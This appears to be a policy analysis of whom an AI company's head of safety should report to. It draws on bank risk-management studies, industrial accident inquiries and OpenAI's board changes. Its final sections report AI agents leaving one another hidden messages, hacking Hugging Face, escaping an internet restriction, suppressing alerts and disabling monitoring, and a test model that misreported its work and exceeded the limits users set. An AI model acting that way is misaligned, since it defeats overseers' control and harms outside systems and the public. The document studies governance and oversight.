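| Regulation YY: chief risk officer | The bank, with no person or body specified | Not specified | Risk committee and chief executive | Not specified, though the officer oversees risk limits |
| Basel principles: chief risk officer | Board or risk committee approves | Board or risk committee approves | Board or risk committee | At some banks, the officer can veto loans |
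| 14 CFR Part 5: airline safety managers | Accountable executive | Not specified, but the accountable executive controls staffing | Accountable executive | Accountable executive, or the regulator |
| 10 CFR 50, Appendix B: quality assurance staff | Management | Management | A management level that protects their independence | Not specified, though the licence sets shutdown limits and the regulator can order a shutdown |

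## Does a direct line to the board make companies safer?

There is little evidence that a direct line to the board makes companies safer, although banking regulators want risk officers to have one because they expect it to make banks safer. In the best-known study, banks whose risk officer reported to the board lost much less in the 2007–2008 crisis, but only seven banks had that arrangement. Banks that Congress later forced to set up risk committees became no safer. BP and Boeing both had a safety committee of directors, and each still had a serious accident. No researcher appears to have compared the accident records of companies that differ only in whom the head of safety reports to.

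### Banks whose risk officer reported to the board

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined whether how a bank organised its risk management in 2006 predicted its share returns during the crisis, from July 2007 to December 2008. They had basic data on 372 American banks, but only 85, mostly larger ones, published enough about their risk officers and committees to be used for this question. Shares in those 85 banks lost 26% on average.

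The chief risk officer reported directly to the board at seven of the 85 banks and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had neither arrangement. After allowing for differences such as size, capital and the share of assets in loans, Aebi and colleagues found that returns were 24 percentage points higher where the officer reported to the board than at those 72 banks, and 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. Profits followed the same pattern.

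These differences are very large, but they depend on thirteen banks, so one or two unusual banks in either group could have produced much of the result. The main calculation also used 16 variables to explain only 85 returns. The pattern held when the researchers tried a longer crisis period and other measures of performance, but they used the same few banks each time.

The study also compared officers who reported to the board with officers who reported to the chief executive, whereas Regulation YY, which American regulators adopted later, requires officers to report to both. The researchers did not record who could dismiss the officers.

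Their findings on committees were less encouraging. Having a risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, offset by about 5 points for each meeting the committee held in 2006. On those figures, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year for its bank to do as well as one without a committee, but the average committee met four times.

Banks with more independent directors, or more directors who had worked in finance, did no better in the crisis, and in some of the calculations they did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks to make money for shareholders, and that the banks took risks which looked worthwhile until the crisis. A risk officer who reports directly to such a board is reporting to people who want more risk.

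### The risk officer's standing

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012), the other study that people often cite for reporting lines, did not measure them. Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at 72 large bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the American banking system's assets. Four of its six parts describe the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two describe the board's risk committee: whether any independent member had experience in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee.

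Their main measure of danger was a bank's average share-price loss on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7%. Between 1995 and 2010, a bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index (a fairly ordinary difference between two banks) lost about 5% less on this measure the following year, or roughly 4.4% instead of 4.7%. When they compared each bank only with itself over time, the reduction was about 13%. Banks that scored well before the crisis also had fewer bad loans during it.

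High-scoring banks seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the disproportionately large holdings of the very largest banks.

If this evidence carries over to AI companies, it supports giving the head of safety rank and pay, and putting people who understand the subject on the committee. A chief executive could give the head of safety rank and pay without the board.

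### Which came first, the careful bank or the risk officer?

A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and appoint a powerful risk officer. Its good record would then come from its caution, and a reckless bank that copied its organisation chart would gain little. The same problem would arise with AI developers, because a company whose directors care about safety is more likely to give its head of safety a direct line to them.

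Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that a bank's basic way of doing business probably shapes both its risks and its controls. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks in the following years and improved it no faster, which suggests that banks don't build up risk management in response to bad experiences. After further tests, Ellul and Yerramilli thought that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain their whole result, but they admitted that the effects of risk appetite and risk controls are very hard to separate. Aebi and colleagues had no good way to separate them either.

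A law that forces every bank above a certain size to change its structure gives a fairer test, because reckless banks have to comply too. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. The economist Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and three colleagues used the law to test both requirements, and described the results in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023).

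Balasubramanyan and colleagues made two comparisons, using data from 2005 to 2018. The first compared the change in risk at banks that had to create a committee or a risk officer with the change at large banks that already had them. The second compared banks on either side of the $10 billion line, which are similar except that the law applies only to those above it. They ran 120 calculations, using five measures of risk. Risk was significantly lower after the change in 3% of the calculations and significantly higher in 14%, with no clear effect in the remaining 83%.

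The finding is stronger for committees than for risk officers, because too few banks were close to $50 billion for the risk officer comparison. It also does not isolate the effect of the reporting line. A bank could satisfy the law with a weak risk officer and a committee that asked few questions, and the economists thought some banks might treat the requirement as a nuisance.

In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026) compared banks that chose to set up a risk committee with banks that were required to. They also found no fall in risk at the banks that were required to. Banks that set one up voluntarily had smaller losses on their worst days, although their shares were more volatile overall. When members of a voluntary committee had expertise in risk, the bank had fewer bad loans and earned more for the risk it took. Having such expertise among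 half the members was associated with bad loans lower by a quarter of a percentage point of assets, a large difference given that the average for banks with a committee was half a point in 2006.

The problem of the careful bank applies here too, because boards that volunteered for a committee and chose experts for it probably differed in other ways. Stulz and colleagues also counted any bank that formed a committee in 2010 or later as unwilling, though some may have wanted one anyway.

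Stulz and colleagues interviewed nineteen chairs of risk committees, fourteen of them at banks. All eighteen who answered a question about their main contact at the company named the chief risk officer, and several said that the two could call each other when something came up. Stulz and colleagues took this as evidence that the committees do more than approve what management proposes, though the chairs were describing their own work. The chairs also said that their committees spent more than half their meeting time on regulatory matters and rarely disagreed with management about risk policy. If a law made every AI developer create a safety committee, those committees might likewise spend much of their time on compliance, particularly at companies whose directors did not want one.

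### Shareholders' losses and other people's safety

Even a perfect study of bank shares would not measure safety. A fall in the share price shows what shareholders lost, but some steps that protect other people cost shareholders money. Aebi and colleagues cite an international study which found that, during the crisis, financial firms with more independent boards raised more new capital, which made their lenders safer at the expense of existing shareholders. Researchers who judge by share returns would count that prudent step against those boards. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a company's shares can do well for years while outsiders carry the risk.

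Injuries at work are closer to what people mean by safety. SafeWork NSW, in *Strengthening the priority of WHS for business leaders*, studied a sample of large listed Australian companies. Those whose board had a social responsibility committee tended to have better safety outcomes, as did those that took safety into account in executives' pay. This is again a correlation, and a social responsibility committee is not a reporting line for the head of safety. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026), a review of the research for an international standard, concludes that senior managers, including chief executives, improve safety when they set a direction, show that they care about safety and check progress systematically. That supports making the chief executive responsible for safety, though the benefit depends on the chief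 executive doing these things.

Injury figures can also mislead a board about rare disasters, as they did at BP.

### BP

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined safety at BP's five American refineries and reported in January 2007. BP had been counting injuries to individual workers, such as falls and cuts. Those injuries were declining, and managers took this as a sign that the refineries were also good at preventing fires and explosions. The two kinds of safety are largely unrelated, since a refinery can prevent falls and still neglect its pressure valves.

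BP's directors had been monitoring refinery safety, but they relied on information from management. The Baker panel found a large gap between what the company believed about its safety systems and how they worked. It faulted executives and refinery managers for the flaws in these systems, and the directors for not making sure that management had put good ones in place.

The panel recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor for at least five years to report to it annually on the refineries, so that directors would get information from someone outside management. BP appointed Duane Wilson, a retired oil executive who had served on the panel. BP also had a standing committee of outside directors for safety, ethics and the environment. On paper, the monitor and the committee gave safety a stronger line to the board than it has at most companies today.

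Three years later, in April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The monitor's work had covered only refineries, so it gave the directors no independent view of drilling. Executives from BP and from Transocean, which owned the rig, were on board that day to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day's work. The companies were still using such injuries to judge safety offshore, although that measure had misled BP about Texas City.

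The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster traced most of the mistakes to management failures at BP, Transocean and Halliburton, the contractor that cemented the well. The crew and BP's supervisors had misread a pressure test that showed the well was not sealed. Engineers had repeatedly changed their plans in the last days without a proper check on whether the changes together increased the danger. A board committee that meets every month or two could hardly have heard about any of this in time.

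BP had also just reorganised the people who ran the well, so that its engineers and operations staff reported to different managers. Three days before the explosion, the well's operations manager wrote to his boss that he no longer knew what he had the authority to decide. Campos and colleagues recommend that AI companies make a similar separation, between advisers and the people with deadlines, but at BP it came in the middle of a dangerous job and left people unsure who was in charge.

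BP already had the committee and the monitor. After the disaster, its new chief executive, Bob Dudley, added a safety division whose head reported to him. The division had its own experts inside the operating units and the power to intervene in their work, including by stopping a job immediately.

### Boeing

Boeing's board came closer than any other in these cases to designing the safety organisation itself. In April 2019, a month after the second 737 MAX crash, the directors formed a committee to review how the company designed and built aircraft. That September the board published the committee's recommendations. The committee proposed a new safety organisation to review all aspects of product safety and investigate employees' complaints of undue pressure. It also recommended that engineers throughout the company stop reporting to the heads of the businesses that sold the aircraft and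 report instead to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive.

Dennis Muilenburg, then the chief executive, announced the changes within days. The head of the new organisation reported to both the chief engineer and a new safety committee of the board. The later court settlement kept a similar reporting line. The directors had therefore chosen the structure, as in arrangement 4, but left executives to run it.

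On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an almost new 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon, though nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that others could repair some rivets, and someone had refitted it without the four bolts needed to hold it in place. Nobody had recorded the job, so the inspectors did not know to check it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had not given its factory workers adequate training, guidance and supervision for removing parts. It also blamed the FAA for ineffective oversight.

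In 2019 the directors responded to a design fault by giving design engineers more independence. The missing bolts were a fault in assembly, so the accident does not show that the 2019 changes failed at what they were meant to do. But the new safety organisation and the board's committee were responsible for the safety of the whole product. The investigators reported on the factory and the regulator but did not establish what the committee had heard about either, so outsiders cannot tell whether the warnings never reached the directors or reached them and led to nothing.

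A panel of outside experts reported to the FAA the next month. Congress had ordered the review after the MAX crashes, and the experts had done most of their work before the door panel blew out. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and interviewed over 250 people. They found that senior managers and other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture, and that many employees could not explain how its safety management system worked. Boeing had not made the system's procedures part of people's jobs.

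The experts also examined the small group of Boeing employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf, and whose independence matters a great deal. Boeing had changed their reporting lines so that managers with deadlines had fewer chances to pressure them. The experts thought this was an improvement, but found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings that decide who is furloughed first.

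### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's board had a risk committee, but the bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, although Regulation YY required one. The previous officer left the role in April, and the bank announced a replacement at the end of December. The bank failed on 10 March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day.

The vacancy does not explain the bank's losses well, because the bank made its largest mistake while it still had a chief risk officer. It put its customers' deposits into long-term bonds, mostly in 2020 and 2021, and these lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. A good risk officer might have persuaded the bank that year to sell some of the bonds or insure itself against further losses.

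The committee met 18 times in 2022, more than four times as often as the average committee in the study by Aebi and colleagues. But management did not give the board adequate information about the bank's risks, according to an April 2023 review of the failure led by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. The review also found that management's reports did not properly draw attention to the danger of a run until November 2022. When the bank's own model showed that rising interest rates would hurt it badly, the bank changed the model's assumptions so that the risk looked smaller.

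Barr blamed the directors and executives first. The directors had not held executives to account, and executives' pay depended on short-term profits and the share price but not on any measure of risk. He also blamed the Federal Reserve's own supervisors, who had seen some of the weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough.

An AI company's safety committee would be in a similar position if its head of safety left and nobody replaced them for months. The directors could meet every three weeks and still see only management's numbers. They could reduce the danger by requiring the company to name an acting head at once and hearing from the testers directly in the meantime. An AI model's test results are at least as easy to make look better as the results of a bank's interest-rate model, since somebody has to choose the tests and decide what counts as passing.

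### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts on board. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during the launch sixteen days earlier and made a hole that let in hot gas. NASA is a government agency without a board of directors, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered at length whom safety staff should answer to.

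The managers of the shuttle programme were responsible for its budget and schedule, and they also decided whether the shuttle could fly when it did not meet a technical requirement. Foam had fallen off on earlier flights without destroying a shuttle, and managers had come to treat the foam loss as a maintenance problem. They were also under pressure to complete part of the International Space Station by February 2004, and had passed around a screen saver counting down to that date.

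NASA had a safety office at its headquarters, but the office had no direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff, who depended on the shuttle programme for funding. During the flight, engineers worried about the wing tried several times to have military satellites or telescopes photograph it. Managers did not pursue the requests, and the safety staff in the meetings did not press them to. The engineers' concerns never reached the agency's leaders in a form that called for a decision.

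The investigators blamed NASA's organisation and culture as much as the foam. They recommended a separate engineering authority that would control the technical requirements and alone could grant exceptions to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. They also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff. One of their models was the US Navy's submarine safety programme, under which no certified submarine had been lost. It keeps technical approval separate from the managers who have to deliver the vessel.

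This is the clearest support in any of these cases for changing who controls safety staff, and it counts against placing an AI company's release testers under its head of research. That executive might then decide whether to release a model that had narrowly failed a test, a decision much like those the shuttle's managers made. But the Columbia investigators recommended moving authority to another part of the same executive hierarchy, so a chief executive could follow their advice without a board vote, by giving the testers a separate budget and manager.

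Accident reports are also biased, because investigators study companies where something went wrong. If a safety committee prevented an explosion, there was no accident to investigate. The cases of BP, Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank therefore show only that a committee or a reporting line is not enough. They don't show how often one helps. The bank studies include companies that came through well, but they have not isolated the effect of the reporting line. Together, the accident reports and bank studies give an AI company more reason to keep its testers independent of launch dates than to believe that only directors can ensure that independence.

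## What happened at OpenAI when board and chief executive divided the work?

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's directors gained more and more power to stop a release, while its executives continued to decide who did safety work and whom they reported to. In July 2026 the executives put the safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety. That month, agents running on models that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, before there was a release for the directors to block.

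### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Altman. Tasha McCauley, who had joined the board five years earlier and voted to dismiss him, gave her reasons in a recorded deposition that a jury saw in May 2026. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she had thought the nonprofit structure could resist investor pressure, but only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed. She described lies, resistance to oversight and concerns from other senior leaders, and said directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them.

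Altman told the same jury that he had not tried to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He agreed that trust between him and the board had broken down.

After the board dismissed Altman, McCauley and other directors heard that he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were calling employees and describing an "evil coup". Altman returned within days and McCauley resigned. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left.

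The episode did not formally change the board's power over releases or the chief executive's power over the organisation. But it removed directors who had been willing to challenge the chief executive, and those who stayed learned how hard it was to make a dismissal last.

### A veto, then a committee

On 18 December 2023, OpenAI published guidelines that gave its board a veto over releases but no authority over the testing team. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) presented them as another sign that the company was giving its directors more power.

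The committee that the board formed on 28 May 2024 could make recommendations to the full board but had no veto (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of the four directors who led it, so he helped advise the board on the safety of his own management's work. The committee's first task was to review OpenAI's processes and safeguards within 90 days.

The chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security also sat on this first version of the SSC. This gave the people who ran the safety teams direct contact with directors, but the chief executive would have heard any criticism of management at the same time.

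In September 2024 the board replaced this committee with one that did not include Altman, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it, and the other members were the chief executive of the website Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. The committee could now oversee the safety evaluations of major models and delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns. The change gave the committee more power over releases and more independence from Altman, but he still decided how to organise the safety teams.

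### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California stepped in, it kept the nonprofit in control and turned the business into a public benefit corporation. In October 2025, both agreed conditionally not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's conditions in full, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's.

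Only the parent appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. These rights come with a special class of shares, which only the parent's board can decide to give up.

The SSC remained a committee of the parent's board, so OpenAI used a contract to make the committee's decisions binding on the company. Under the memorandum, the parent and the company must sign an agreement that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.

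OpenAI's certificate of incorporation also requires its directors to consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security, whereas directors of other public benefit corporations balance their mission against shareholders' financial interests. If OpenAI's directors follow the rule, it largely answers the objection that a board may want the same profitable but dangerous release as its chief executive. But the rule would be difficult to enforce, because a director who wanted an early release could argue that it served the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most work, benefits all of humanity.

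The SSC can require safeguards for a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The SSC's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly receive, along with anything else they get about safety. This keeps him from being left out of the directors' discussions, but he would still be poorly informed if management told all the directors too little. The memorandum does not provide for private meetings between him and the head of safety.

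None of the memorandum's 28 paragraphs expressly covers who appoints or removes the head of safety, what budget the safety teams get or whom they report to. The approval right might still apply to these decisions, since moving the safety team is arguably an "action relating to safety and security". But the memorandum ties that phrase to the company's "processes and practices" in developing and deploying models, and a lawyer for the company could argue that this means tests and safeguards, not how teams are organised.

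The contract may settle the point, and California is entitled to a copy. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, says OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security". If the contract covers only models and safeguards, OpenAI has arrangement 2 with an unusually strong veto. If it also covers changes to the safety teams, OpenAI has arrangement 3.

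The contract might also determine whether the SSC can stop a training run. The memorandum expressly mentions halting a release, but it does not list pausing training among the SSC's powers. The SSC could plausibly demand safeguards during training, since its oversight extends to "model development".

Another provision could give the SSC some independence from management without changing the safety teams. The company must give its nonprofit parent, free of charge, the services and staff the parent reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could use this right to obtain analysts or testers who work for the SSC. But all the SSC's members serve part-time, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

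The attorneys general also secured ways to monitor the arrangement. OpenAI must notify California before any material change to the SSC's authority, and Delaware before significant changes in corporate governance. Senior people from the company must be available to meet California's officials every quarter. The duty to notify California would probably not apply if a chief executive moved the safety team under the head of research, because the SSC's formal authority would not change.

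### What witnesses told the Musk jury

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued Altman, Brockman and the company, claiming that they had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich themselves. On 18 May 2026, the jury decided in less than two hours that he had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed his claims. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had neglected safety, or whether what witnesses said about it was accurate. Musk said he would appeal.

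Kolter gave the most useful evidence on whether the SSC uses its power. In testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said that the committee had formally requested a delay "two times", that its requests for more data had held up models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. The veto is therefore more than a formality, but Kolter was describing his own committee's work as a defence witness, and Not For Private Gain notes that the public has few details of when and why the delays happened. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether the SSC stopped something dangerous or asked for a few more days of tests.

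Kolter also told the jury that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety. He said about 200 people worked on safety there, in teams that included safety systems, preparedness, model policy and investigations.

Campbell said that while she worked at OpenAI, it came to focus less on research and more on products. In 2024 she belonged to the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence and how to reduce them. At the end of that year, when the SSC already had the power to delay releases, she learned that OpenAI would dissolve the team. The company let its members look for other jobs there, but she saw none that would let her continue the work, and left. She thought OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without such work.

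Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told Altman that Helen Toner, McCauley and others had accused him of dishonesty, including about safety processes. Altman disputed how Molo described some of the testimony. The judge told jurors not to treat lawyers' questions and statements as facts.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, gave the most direct evidence on the board's proper role. He said that a nonprofit's board oversees the people who manage the organisation rather than managing it itself, and that choosing and judging the chief executive is an especially important part of that oversight. Although he was hired to criticise OpenAI's governance, he described something close to arrangement 2.

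But Schizer thought directors should judge more than results. Musk's lawyers claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it did not need one. Schizer testified that, if this was true, a board could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe. That is a sensible standard where disasters are rare, but directors can apply it only if somebody tells them the review did not happen.

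### The safety teams in 2026

OpenAI's management kept changing the safety teams while the board's power over releases grew. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* dates several team closures, and the table lists them alongside the changes in the board's powers.

| Date | Board's power over releases | Safety teams |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Board can block a release that management considers safe | No change |
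| May 2024 | A committee that includes Altman can make recommendations | OpenAI closes Superalignment |
| September–October 2024 | A committee without Altman can delay releases | OpenAI closes AGI Readiness |
| October 2025 | The committee can halt a release even if the company's thresholds allow it | No change |
| February 2026 | No change | OpenAI closes Mission Alignment |
| July 2026 | No change | OpenAI puts the safety teams under a vice president of research and safety |

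In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to Superalignment, its team for keeping future AI under human control. OpenAI closed the team within a year, after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Because the board could only block releases, it had no formal way to make management keep the 20% promise.

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left in a reorganisation. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the first vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Chen said the change would give safety staff an earlier say in decisions about models, which is the argument for integration discussed above. According to TNW, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety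 organisation under a research lead. Heidecke announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Not For Private Gain, so the attack does not explain the reorganisation.

A second change is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report, then added OpenAI's denial on 18 August. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that the leaders of its work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. TNW admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

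In both accounts, different senior people handle different dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness since February, moved to a narrower job studying the implications of self-improving AI. TNW was concerned that no single team now saw all the risks together. According to OpenAI, Jain sees them all, but the safety teams she leads report to an executive who is also responsible for research.

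Neither TNW nor Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reported whether the SSC approved the July move, was consulted or told about it beforehand, or learned of it afterwards. OpenAI's denial in August, as TNW quoted it, did not mention the committee. If the contract treats such a move as an action relating to safety and security, management needed the SSC's approval. If not, management could proceed without it, and Kolter could only ask questions.

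### A danger that arose before release

The Hugging Face attack grew out of decisions that OpenAI's staff made while training and testing models. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events, largely from disclosures by OpenAI and its researchers. In May, a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were leaving one another messages, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to a particular evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. Automated monitors that read the models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. About a week after the attack, once Hugging Face had made it public, OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible.

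The SSC's best-defined power, over releases, did not apply because nobody was asking to release anything. Its oversight of model development could have covered the tests if somebody had told the SSC about the message board or the decision not to stop the evaluation. Not For Private Gain did not know whether anyone had done so. OpenAI has since said that the SSC will oversee its investigation of the attack.

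A direct line from the head of safety to the SSC might not have helped, because the staff who first saw the messages did not recognise a danger and so had no warning to pass on. By 27 June there was more to report. A rule requiring the testing team to refer every suspected escape to someone outside the team, like the aviation rule on who may accept a risk, would have forced a second opinion on whether to continue. Management could write such a rule, and so could the SSC if its powers extend that far.

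OpenAI's written rules were also unclear about internal work. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, sets safety rules that cover models the company uses internally. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to comply with new laws, applies mostly to models in use outside the company. Under the older framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Not For Private Gain points out that the newer framework does not give the group that responsibility, and that the older one, which predates the restructuring, does not reflect the SSC's power to require further safeguards. An employee would have had trouble identifying from these documents everyone who could stop a dangerous test. In August OpenAI said it would revise the older framework.

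### Paul Christiano joins the committee

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the parent is now called, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing advanced models for the American government. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment gave the SSC a second member who can judge technical evidence for himself, but it did not add to the committee's powers.

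Christiano's appointment also helped OpenAI with a deadline. Apart from Kolter, all the nonprofit parent's directors had also sat on the company's board, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California wanted at least one more director to serve only the parent within a year of the restructuring. Christiano appears to satisfy Delaware's condition but may not satisfy California's, which asks for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the nonprofit parent). That could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025. Two other directors had joined both boards since the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain noted that they each run a company that is a significant customer of OpenAI.

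Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He thought that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He said that his joining OpenAI was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its practices, and he wanted outsiders to judge the company by behaviour and results that they could verify.

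Christiano's expertise helps with the problem of directors who cannot question a technical report, but less with their lack of time. He kept a post as a senior adviser at the government's AI testing centre, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. The Safety and Security Committee still needs people who can follow the tests from day to day.

The memorandum does not expressly give the SSC a vote on dismissing safety staff. So when OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in October, the contract's scope again determined whether the committee could do more than inquire.

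### Who withheld GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Jain told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In tests, it sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or misreported what it had done. It was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within the limits users set.

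The press accounts do not name the person or body that decided. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, relaying a report by CNBC, attributes the decision only to OpenAI. Jain explained the decision publicly but may not have made it. Altman or Chen could have made it on her advice, or the SSC could have required it. Kolter's testimony shows that the committee sometimes delays models.

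The case supports different conclusions depending on who decided to withhold the model. If management did, a safety team under a research executive still had enough influence to stop a product shortly before its planned launch and a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, which would favour leaving structure to the chief executive. If the SSC forced the decision, the case shows the value of a veto that management does not control. OpenAI also had less to lose by withholding this model than by withholding an entirely new product, because it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and had other models on the way.

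A few days earlier, on 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. A monitor alerted staff after 15 minutes, and they ended the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and the use of tools for its most capable models until it had further safeguards. This was a pause before release, which the memorandum does not expressly let the SSC order. Mint does not report who ordered it.

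### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Neither claim is for breach of the memorandum that his office had signed with OpenAI about a year earlier. No court has ruled on the allegations.

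The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges in its opening paragraphs that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and "without proper oversight". OpenAI allegedly removed safeguards from experimental models while assuring the public that it strictly controlled and constantly monitored such tests. The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. "Oversight" here means people and monitors watching the models, not directors supervising executives. A failure to watch the models does not prove that directors failed to supervise executives, though well-informed directors would have had reason to ask why the monitors were off.

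Bonta blames an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Six months earlier, Kolter had sworn that this was not his experience.

The complaint also cites more than 80 cases, reported to the state by OpenAI, in which the company lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta also points to OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and switched off monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents can do that, a committee that relies on the company's monitoring may receive a clean report because the monitoring failed.

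OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out one company for a problem every major AI developer had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and had strengthened its safeguards. The state's complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" (quoted from CyberScoop in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times. OpenAI also says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. In reply, the state points to an agent that allegedly hacked into an Australian government health statistics site in June.

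California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. An order to monitor agents better would bind OpenAI whether its safety teams reported to the head of research, the chief executive or the SSC.

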